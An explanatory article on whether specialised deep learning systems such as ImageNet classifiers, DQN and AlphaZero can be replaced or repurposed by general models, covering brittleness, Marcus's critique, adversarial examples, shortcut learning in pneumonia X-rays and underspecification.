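# Specialised deep learning systems: whether they can be replaced or repurposed, and how far AI is from general intelligence

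## What it means to replace or repurpose a trained network

Deep learning is a way of making software by adjusting the internal numbers, called weights, of a network of simple numerical units until its outputs fit a large set of examples. For most of the 2010s, engineers used it to build specialised models, each trained or tuned for one task or domain, such as labelling photographs, transcribing speech or playing Go. Much of the literature calls these systems "narrow". General-purpose models came later, and the best known are the large language models behind chatbots. A single one, trained on broad data, performs many tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each. A working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability.

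The owners of a specialised network can repurpose it by adapting it to a task it was not trained for, or replace it by giving its task to a different model. Both words cover several distinct claims, and an image classifier is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

### A network with 1,000 possible answers

The standard classifier is trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ran on it from 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions. Contestants trained on about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, according to *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016). The categories include "sea snake", "sandwich" and "vase", and the labels came largely from crowd workers, as *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) notes.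 The 2015 winner was ResNet, the design that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced. Its five best guesses missed the right label for only 3.57% of test photographs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts the error rate of a trained person at about 5%.

A photograph usually enters such a network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so 150,528 numbers. The layers transform these numbers step by step, and the last layer produces 1,000 scores, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, one per category. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

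p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

During training, the loss for one photograph is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the photograph's labelled category, y. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over the whole set.

The network can perform only this one task. Users can't ask it questions, and its output can't express the number of dogs or the position of a sandwich. The input format is the least rigid part. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) reports that ResNets trained on small crops of a picture also work on larger ones, since they apply the same filters at every position. The output layer is stricter because its probabilities have to add up to one, so a classifier outputs a category even when none fits. In *Multimodal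 Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs and found that 4.3% showed no object from any of the 1,000 categories. For instance, the list doesn't include "seagull", so a seagull is classified as an albatross, a breakwater or whatever else scores highest.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

Finally, the weights fit one training distribution, P, which is the range of inputs the training examples came from and how often each occurs. Developers test a network on photographs from P that they held back from training, and a good result shows generalisation within the distribution. It does not guarantee good performance on another distribution, Q, such as hospital scans or pencil drawings. Training directly reduces only the expected loss under P, which can differ from the expected loss under Q.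 A change from P to Q is called a distribution shift, and performance under Q measures generalisation outside the distribution.

Some shifts in the data change the task, while others leave it the same for a person. A network is brittle if it loses much of its performance under a shift that leaves the task the same. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) lists Model Soups ViT-G, a leading specialised classifier, at 90.9% accuracy on ImageNet photographs but 74.2% on sketches, although most people would still recognise a sketched leopard.

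Critics made the same charge in the 1980s against expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge in hand-written rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. His example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. When used as intended, it scored about as well as experts in bacterial disease. But for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline, and the patient would most likely die well before the course ended. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, traced the fault to missing general knowledge and set out to write that knowledge down by hand. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) holds that systems trained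 on large amounts of data are just as brittle. In one respect the classifier is worse than MYCIN, which replied "unrecognized response" when a user typed in a bacterium it had no entry for.

McCarthy's definition combines failure on unfamiliar inputs with difficulty of extension, two problems that are better treated separately. Trained networks have turned out rather different from expert systems on extension, because a classifier's weights can be reused. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper on Lenat's project, criticises a skin-disease program whose rules nobody could reuse, even for closely related problems.

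### How a task changes hands

To repurpose the ImageNet classifier, an engineer replaces the 1,000-way output layer with a new one that has, say, five outputs for five kinds of tissue, then continues training on a smaller set of labelled scans. The long first round of training on ImageNet is called pretraining, and the short second round is called fine-tuning. This works because the earlier layers respond to edges, textures and shapes that appear in many kinds of image. The result is still a specialised model, with a new training distribution and a new fixed list of answers, and it can no longer name the objects in the original 1,000 classes.

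One specialised model can also replace another. In the ImageNet contest, a better purpose-built network replaced the previous one nearly every year, but we learn little about generality from such replacements.

In the more debated case, a general-purpose model replaces the specialised network without any training for the task. The user gives the model the photograph, an instruction and the list of 1,000 names, and it writes out one of the names. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, and adding a 1,001st category takes one more line of text.

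### The senses of "replace"

Comparing the efficiency of these routes requires a definition of efficiency, which can refer to the accuracy a model reaches, the number of examples it needs, or the computation it uses for each prediction. Computation can itself be measured by the number of weights, the number of arithmetic operations or the running speed, and *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) shows that these measures can rank the same models in different orders. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) found that network layers had unequal running times even when their operation count was held constant.

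*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, similarly sorts uses of the word "replace" into eight senses. The review covers language models that take over from specialised architectures, but its definitions apply to any successor. Seven of the senses are properties that one can check separately.

| Sense | What has to hold | On the 1,000-category task |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Equal accuracy | Share of held-back photographs labelled correctly |
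| Statistical | Equal data needs | Labelled photographs needed to reach a given accuracy |
| Computational | Equal computing cost at equal accuracy | Operations or seconds per photograph |
| Robustness | Equal performance under distribution shift | Accuracy on sketches or blurred photographs |
| Practical | Equal cost in use, delay and calibration | Price per label, and whether stated confidence matches the hit rate |
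| Structural | Equal use of the regularity built into the specialised design | Whether recognition survives when the object moves across the frame |
| Universal | Works on many kinds of task without redesign | Everything else the same model can do |

Rezaee, who screened the papers alone, concludes that the literature contains no evidence of general replacement. The definitions don't depend on whether that conclusion is correct.

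The classifier shows how far the senses come apart. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the full list of categories and found it 76.4% accurate, against 90.1% for the specialised EVA-02. Functional replacement fails, at least against the best specialist. Against an older one the answer is less clear: the 152-layer ResNet of 2015 got 78.7% right in the tests of *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, on all 1,000 categories where Kisel and colleagues scored photographs from 625. Much also depends on the answer key. On the corrected labels GPT-4o rose to 82.4% while EVA-02 stayed at 90.0%, which suggests that the specialist had partly learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers. And the form of the question matters more than either. When Kisel and colleagues offered GPT-4o four options per photograph, three of them random, it scored 99.6% on a sample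 where the full list brought it 74.7%. Anyone quoting the four-option figure could announce that the specialist had lost. (The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and the researchers left out the newer GPT-5 because of trouble with its interface, so the scores are no guide to the models of late 2026.)

The general model looks far better on data needs, because it reached its score without any fine-tuning on the 1.28 million labelled photographs. But its pretraining used far more data than that, and might have included ImageNet pictures, which have been public for years. Ramachandran and colleagues tested for this with photographs that appeared online only after the models' release, and found no sign that earlier exposure had distorted the results. Statistical replacement is therefore plausible if one counts only the examples the new user must supply, but doubtful if one counts the pretraining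 data as well.

The results on robustness are similarly mixed. In tests by Ramachandran and colleagues, GPT-4o fell from 77.2% on ImageNet photographs to 67.3% on sketches, a loss of about 10 points, while Model Soups lost almost 17. The general model is less brittle, but it is also less accurate on sketches. Accuracy on sketches matters more to someone choosing a model for that purpose, while the size of the drop matters more to someone who cannot predict what inputs the model will receive.

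Replacing a specialised image classifier with a general model fails most plainly on the amount of computation. The 152-layer ResNet needs 11.3 billion operations for a photograph, according to *Transfer Learning for Action Unit Recognition* (2018). OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, but Qwen3-VL, an open model in the comparison by Kisel and colleagues, uses about 22 billion weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. At roughly one operation per weight, reading a list of 1,000 names takes at least 22 trillion operations, about 2,000 times the ResNet's total. An operator who labels many photographs against one list can store and reuse most of that work, but each word of the answer still takes more operations than the ResNet's whole prediction.

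When multi-purpose models replace specialised ones for sorting short texts, accuracy holds up but energy use rises. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) compared the two kinds of model on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. The multi-purpose models had the higher average accuracy, but one of them, BLOOMz-7B, emitted 4.67 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 1,000 queries, against 0.32 grams for a specialised sentiment model. The difference comes from the output layer, where the specialised model applies a softmax to two categories and the general model selects "positive" or "negative" from its entire vocabulary. These models are now old and the ratio will have changed, but the difference in construction remains. The general model's energy use is also harder to predict, whereas a ResNet performs the same operations for every photograph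 of a given size. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured 95 joules per response for one language model in conversation and 2,192 joules for the same model on problem solving, mostly because the answers were longer.

Software that expects one of 1,000 labels also has to handle a general model's answers when they are not on the list. GPT-4o gave such answers in 5.3% of cases, despite clear instructions, and LLaVA-OneVision, another general model, did so in 26.8%. Kisel and colleagues matched each of these answers to the category name closest in meaning, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy by one point.

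### Replacing a specialised model and directing one

Rezaee's eighth sense, orchestration, is a different kind of claim. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a photograph shows, and the chatbot passes the photograph to a ResNet, receives "albatross" and writes a polite sentence around it. The user sees one general system, but the ResNet still does the recognition, with the same fixed list of labels and the same brittleness. If someone switches the ResNet off, the chatbot has to rely on whatever vision it has of its own. The general model has taken over the conversation and the choice of tool, but it has not replaced the classifier in any of the senses in the table.

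To separate such cases, Rezaee asks where the computation that exploits the input's structure happens. The language model may do it internally as it processes text. It may instead write a program that does the work or call an outside tool, and both count as orchestration. A separate encoder may also process the input before the language model receives it, and Rezaee puts most current models that accept images in this group. This complicates the comparison above, because when a general-purpose model labels a photograph, a vision network inside it may do part of the work. In that case, specialisation has moved into a component of the general-purpose model.

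A specialised model can still be worth keeping for a general model to direct. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) cites a score of 60.6% on ImageNet for GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, against 74.8% for CLIP-L, a dedicated vision model, with all 1,000 options in the prompt. The paper reports that connecting a language model to a trained vision model, with a step of reflection on the answer, improves accuracy on the same benchmark.

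## One network for each task, 2012 to 2018

The idea that a deep learning system does one job very well and no others comes from how researchers built the field's first famous systems. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest with a deep network that almost halved the error rate, according to *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021). Computer-vision researchers quickly dropped their hand-designed methods. Also in 2012, Google put a deep network into voice search on Android phones. Both teams collected many examples of one task and trained a network for that task alone.

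### Forty-nine games, forty-nine networks

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, moved from labelling pictures to playing video games. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, learned Atari games from nothing but the pixels on the screen and the score. It takes in the last few frames, s, and outputs one number, Q(s, a), for each joystick action a. That number estimates the reward the player will collect from then on after taking the action. Each move produces a reward r and a new screen s′, and training reduces the squared gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one:

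loss = (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here max picks the best action a′ available on the new screen, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. DQN also stores its past frames and trains on them repeatedly. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN performed much worse when the researchers switched this replay off.

DeepMind trained DQN on 49 games and compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. The researchers put the scores on a common scale, on which random play counts as 0 and the tester as 100:

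100 × (DQN score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

DQN reached or passed the bar for "human level", 75 on this scale, on 29 of the 49 games. DeepMind used the same network design and training settings for every game and did not give the network the rules. But it trained the network anew for each game, as Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, so the result was 49 models, each with vision and play specific to its game.

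### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's board-game programs followed the same pattern with far stronger results. In Go, two players surround territory with stones on a 19-by-19 grid. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that conventional programming had failed at the game because nobody could write down good rules of thumb for judging a position. For AlphaGo, DeepMind therefore trained one network on roughly 30 million positions from human games to predict the player's move, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A separate network learned from self-play games to predict the winner from a position. During a match, a search program used both networks to decide which sequences of moves to examine and how good they were. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

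AlphaGo Zero (2017) was trained without the human games. It started from random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Later that year DeepMind applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and called the result AlphaZero.

AlphaZero's network looks at a position and outputs a probability p_a for each move a, together with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, a tree search tries out several hundred continuations, spending most of its effort on moves that the network rates highly. The share of the search that each move received, π_a, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Once the game is over, its actual result z is known too. Training then lowers

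loss = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the forecast towards the real result. The other is the classifier's loss from ImageNet, with the search's preferences in place of a human label. The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn supplies better targets for training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports how much self-play AlphaZero's training took and how it performed in 100-game matches against the strongest programs of the time.

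| Game | Games of self-play | Moves in the output layer | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 4,672 | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 11,259 | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 362 | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so the network's evaluation of positions made up for a search almost 900 times slower. Some chess programmers objected that the match conditions, with a fixed minute per move, handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind later ran 1,000 games under different conditions, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

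*Learning to Play* calls it surprising that one architecture could master chess, shogi and Go, since shogi has more dynamic play than chess and about 10⁷¹ possible positions against 10⁴⁷. The book credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, but "general" has a narrow meaning here. All three are two-player games in which both sides see the whole board, and DeepMind supplied the rules of each. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game. The chess network takes an 8-by-8 board and distributes its probabilities over 4,672 chess moves, so it can't accept a Go position. To get a Go player, DeepMind ran the whole training procedure again, for another 21 million games, rather than repurposing the chess network.

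So AlphaZero's learning method works for chess, shogi and Go, but no single network it produced plays all three. Much of the disagreement about deep learning in these years arose because some people meant the method and others meant the networks. Researchers made early attempts to train one network on several games, but Lake and colleagues describe the benefits for learning new games as modest. Networks trained on games one after another also tended to lose the ability to play the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

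### Two hours of practice against 924

A network that has to learn every task from scratch should need far more practice than a person does. Lake and colleagues, who study human learning, tested this on Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game that DQN played badly. The player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and a blue floe adds nothing until it becomes active again. The player must avoid the water, geese and bears, and get into the finished igloo before time runs out. Catching fish along the way earns extra points. Playing well depends on planning several steps ahead.

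DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, almost 500 times the tester's two hours, but ended with less than 10% of the tester's score. By 2016, improved versions had reached 83% and 96%, but slow learning remained a problem. The version that eventually reached 83% was at 46% after 231 hours, 19% after 116 hours and below 3.5% after two hours. Pressing buttons at random would have earned about 1.5%.

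Two of the paper's authors then tried the game themselves, after each watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. After roughly five minutes of practice they scored 3,520 and 4,060 points, close to the tester's average of 4,335, and within 20 minutes they had reached 7,810 and 6,710. The experiment was very informal, since both players knew what they hoped to show and their single sessions were compared with another person's average. But better controls would hardly close the gap between their minutes of practice and the network's hundreds of hours.

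A reviewer of the paper raised a more serious objection. People come to Frostbite with years of experience of objects, animals and other games, while DQN starts with none, so the two are not really learning the same task. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that their point was that people never start from scratch and machines that learn like people shouldn't either. The reply is fair, but the 924 hours reflect starting with random weights, so we can infer little from them about how fast a network could learn Frostbite after broad experience of other things.

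Lake and colleagues also listed new goals that a person could adopt at once, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, or touching every ice floe exactly once. DQN outputs only estimates of future score, so it would need more training for each new goal. They added that changing the objects' colours would ruin its play, but they did not test this.

### Breakout with the paddle moved

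In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) ran a test of this kind on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They worked at Vicarious, a Californian AI company, and wanted to show the merits of their own system. A Schema Network learns explicit rules of cause and effect between objects, for instance that hitting a brick of a certain colour with the ball earns a point, and then plans backwards from the reward. They compared it with A3C, DeepMind's more efficient successor to DQN.

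The researchers trained A3C on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout and their own system, the Schema Network, on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. They then stopped training and scored both on altered games with the same physics. Because the Schema Network receives a list of objects instead of raw pixels, they also trained a version of A3C whose input included object labels.

| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
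|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| No bricks, three balls to keep in play | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

In another experiment, bricks of six colours added a point to the score and bricks of two colours subtracted one. The colours were in random positions during training, but in the test the researchers put all the point-losing bricks on one side. A player who understands what adds and subtracts points should aim for the other side. The Schema Network did so and averaged 5.77 points, while A3C favoured neither side and averaged −3.80 from the image alone and 1.55 with labels.

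A3C's scores are averages over the best two of five training runs, and they varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points for the raised paddle. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so nobody can work out how far it fell. The 200,000 frames of training amount to less than an hour of play, a thousandth of what DQN had for each game, so lack of practice may explain part of A3C's weakness. The colour experiment is better on this point, because the researchers trained both systems until their scores stopped improving. It is fair to conclude that A3C did not carry its skill over to games a person would find nearly identical, but the results don't show how badly a fully trained Atari network would have done.

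### An optimistic rule and a critique

A general learning method was very valuable to companies even if each network did only one job. Andrew Ng, who was leading an AI team of about 1,200 people at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave executives a rule of thumb in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016): if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts.

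Ng's article is more cautious than the rule alone. He called the kinds of AI in use "extremely limited", since nearly all recent progress came from software that turns an input A into a simple response B. Such software needs many examples, such as tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures for a photo tagger, or tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for a speech recogniser. Each system also has to fit a particular business and its data. Ng was optimistic about how many tasks could be automated, but he expected each one to need its own dataset and its own trained system. People who repeated the rule left out much of this. *The State of Artificial Intelligence*, the notice of a talk he gave at MIT in 2017, quotes the rule in a bolder form that covers "anything" a person can do in under a second.

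In *Deep Learning* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputed the rule. He wrote that people understand a sentence or take in a scene in under a second, and that no machine could do either reliably. His wider critique listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its weak transfer to new tasks, its trouble with common sense, its confusion of cause with correlation, and the difficulty of finding out why a network gives a particular answer.

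He traced many of these to one fault, which he had shown on very small networks in 1997. He trained them to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then handled other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, they answered 14, which is 1110. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit had never had to switch on during training. A person would see that the rule is to repeat the input, but the networks had fitted the examples instead, and adding layers didn't help. Marcus called handling new even numbers interpolation between known examples, and handling odd numbers extrapolation beyond them. He held that the much larger networks of 2018 still could only interpolate.

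Marcus used the altered Breakout games as one of his main pieces of evidence. A popular video of DQN carried the comment that after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the bricks is the best tactic. Marcus replied that the system had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had learned only what to do in very particular situations. He proposed that a fair test of general game playing would check whether learning one first-person shooter made a system better at another with different images and equipment. DeepMind's Atari system would not pass, because it learned each game separately.

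Marcus called deep learning one tool among many and proposed combining it with symbol manipulation, the older style of AI in which programs apply explicit rules to variables. A rule such as "force equals mass times acceleration" works for any numbers, including those nobody has tried.

### What the defenders conceded

Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, responded to this kind of criticism in a 2021 paper. They did not mention Marcus, but they accepted much of his case. They wrote that learning from labels or rewards tends to produce specialised systems that are "often brittle outside of the narrow domain they have been trained on". They agreed that such systems need far more examples than people do and adapt less well when conditions change. They also said that larger models and more data could not alone fix the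 fundamental deficiencies of current deep learning.

Bengio and colleagues disagreed with Marcus about the remedy. A label chosen from N categories carries at most log₂ N bits of information, which is about 10 bits per photograph for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A reward in a game also carries only a few bits. Text, sound and video contain far more. They therefore wanted networks to learn mostly by predicting missing parts of such data, without training for a particular task, and so acquire the background knowledge that people bring to a new problem. They agreed with the aims of symbolic AI, including step-by-step reasoning and the use of variables, but hoped to achieve them inside neural networks. The Next Web's *Pioneers of deep learning think its future is gonna be lit* (2021) took this to mean that neural networks will overcome their shortcomings without symbolic AI. Bengio and colleagues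 wrote only that they "would like to" design such networks.

In practice the two remedies were closer than this suggests. Bengio and colleagues pointed to AlphaGo, where a network's quick estimates guide a deliberate search, as a possible model for reasoning. Because that search is ordinary hand-written code, a supporter of hybrid systems could equally cite AlphaGo as an example.

### Limits of the training and limits of the method

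Marcus qualified most of his ten points with "thus far", and several of them describe how people trained networks at the time. Each network needed its own large set of examples because it started with random weights. It lacked prior knowledge because, as Marcus put it, researchers typically found a database for one problem and had the network learn everything from that. It transferred badly to other games because nobody had trained it on any. These points were accurate, and the defenders accepted most of them, but they count against training for a single task. The reviewer's objection showed that the same is true of the Frostbite example.

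Networks with millions of weights are hard to interpret, whether they are classifiers or chatbots, and engineers still find it hard to guarantee how either will behave on new data. Training a network on more tasks does not by itself reduce these problems.

Marcus's prediction about common sense applied to deep learning as a whole. He wrote that questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt lie essentially outside its proper scope, and that it had little to offer there. He also considered training by prediction on unlabelled data, the approach that Bengio and colleagues later favoured, but did not see it as an advance towards open-ended inference. His prediction was wrong, as today's chatbots are deep networks that acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text, and they answer the polyester question easily. They can also learn a new word from a definition in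 the prompt, such as Marcus's example "schmister", a sister over 10 but under 21. In 2018 he said that deep learning had no mechanism for doing this.

Marcus's claim about extrapolation, on which he based most of his argument for other tools, is harder to judge. A chatbot that gets the polyester question right may have gone beyond its examples in a way the 1997 networks could not. Or its training text may be so broad that the question lies between examples in it, in which case the chatbot is still interpolating. Marcus knew that the range of examples could be widened, but he expected this to help more with pictures than with language, and he underestimated what an enormous amount of text would do. Still, even a broader training set leaves some cases out. Marcus used Go, with its fixed rules, as an example of a domain stable enough to suit deep learning, yet researchers later beat superhuman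 Go programs by steering them into positions unlike those in their self-play games.

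## How trained networks fail outside their training data, 2013 to 2026

A trained network can fail on inputs outside its training distribution, such as a Go position that never arises in self-play. Since 2013 researchers have traced such failures to tiny deliberate changes to the input, reliance on features that predict the answer only in the training data, ordinary shifts in where the data come from, and training data that several quite different models fit equally well.

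### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that accurate image classifiers give wrong answers for some pictures that a person can't tell from the originals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined such adversarial examples as inputs with small changes deliberately chosen to mislead a network as much as possible. Networks misclassify them with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this happens mainly because networks behave too linearly, much like plain weighted sums, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the networks' nonlinearity or overfitting to the training set.

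Tiny changes to many numbers in a photograph can add up to a large change in a category's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the photograph's 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each number that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by 0.01, a change nobody would notice. Each change adds 0.0001 to the score, and together they add about 15. If the other scores stay the same, the softmax multiplies the category's odds by more than three million. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.04.

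So a classifier can be almost unaffected by noise and still change its answer under attack. This also fits the tentative explanation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for why good test results don't reveal the problem. Adversarial inputs may be so improbable that a test set practically never contains one, even though almost every picture in the set has one close to it.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a remedy, adversarial training, which adds such examples to the training set. It lowered a network's ordinary test error on handwritten digits. The Go programs discussed below provide a hard test of whether it also protects a network from new attacks.

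### Shortcuts and the identity of the hospital

Networks can fail without an attacker because they learn shortcuts. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes how networks tend to learn easy features, such as a picture's background or texture, instead of the features of the object itself. They then label the same object differently in new surroundings. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) examines this pattern across several fields of deep learning. Training only lowers the loss, and when a background always appears with an object, relying on the background lowers the loss just as well as relying on the object.

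In medicine, the "background" can be the hospital. Medical researchers usually evaluate a classifier by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting a tie as half. The AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, and 30% of the patients at A are ill but only 2% of those at B. A model that detects only which hospital a scan comes from gives every scan from A a score of 0.30 and every scan from B a score of 0.02.

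| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (300) | B (980) | 294,000 | 1 | 294,000 |
| A (300) | A (700) | 210,000 | ½ | 105,000 |
| B (20) | B (980) | 19,600 | ½ | 9,800 |
| B (20) | A (700) | 14,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | All | 537,600 | | 408,800 |

The AUC on the pooled scans is 408,800 / 537,600, or about 0.76, which looks like the AUC of a moderately useful diagnostic tool. Within either hospital, every scan has the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.50.

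In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe this situation in real data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. This is higher than in the invented example because the pneumonia rates are further apart and most of the healthy patients come from the NIH.

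They then took a network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on X-rays from one hospital or both, and tested it on new patients.

| Trained on | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at NIH | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the jointly trained network ranked patients about as well as the network trained there alone, so most of the gain behind its impressive figure of 0.931 must come from telling the hospitals apart. Networks can do this easily. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from both places. Its clues included the marks that show left and right on the film.

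The researchers' most convincing test changed only the pneumonia rates. They sampled 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at both had pneumonia, the network did as well in Indiana as on the pooled data. When the researchers made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score improved on the pooled data but not in Indiana.

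Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, and the other two showed no clear difference. The jointly trained network had the best score of the three in Indiana, so the second hospital's data may have helped there even though they inflated the pooled result. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to be sure. The network's design dates from 2017 or earlier, so the results don't measure how well the imaging products of 2026 perform, but the arithmetic of the shortcut applies to any model that can identify the hospital.

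### ImageNet with new photographs

Distribution shifts can be much subtler than a change of hospital. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to build a new ImageNet test set exactly as the original had been built. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave crowd workers the same instructions for checking the labels. The new set had 10,000 new pictures in the original categories.

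Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier went from 82.9% to 72.2%, the 152-layer ResNet from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet, which won the contest in 2012, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field.

Chance can't explain a drop this large, since sampling error on 10,000 pictures is about one point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set for almost a decade, so that part of the apparent progress was an illusion. In that case the newest models, which came out of the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost the least. Across all the classifiers, the scores lay close to a straight line:

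new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored one percentage point higher than another on the old pictures typically scored slightly more than one point higher on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly what they had originally. So progress on ImageNet was real, but the reported accuracies depended on small details of how people had selected the pictures.

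The study also gives a reason to doubt that variety in the training data is enough. Recht and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, where the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. ImageNet has about 24 times as many training pictures and far more variety, yet its classifiers were not clearly more robust. (Researchers still dispute how much the even broader training of later models such as CLIP helps.)

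### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is about models that have equal test scores but behave differently in use. Underspecification means that the training data and the test together do not determine which of these models a developer gets.

In the simplest case, a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if a scan shows a cloudy patch in the lung and x₂ is 1 if it carries a certain hospital's mark. If the patch and the mark always occur together in the training data, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the loss. A model with weights 1 and 0 relies on the patch, and a model with weights 0 and 1 relies on the mark, but they agree on every training scan and every test scan. At a hospital that doesn't use the mark, the first model outputs 1 for a patient with a cloudy patch and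 the second outputs 0. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them, and therefore which feature the model relies on more, depends only on their random starting values.

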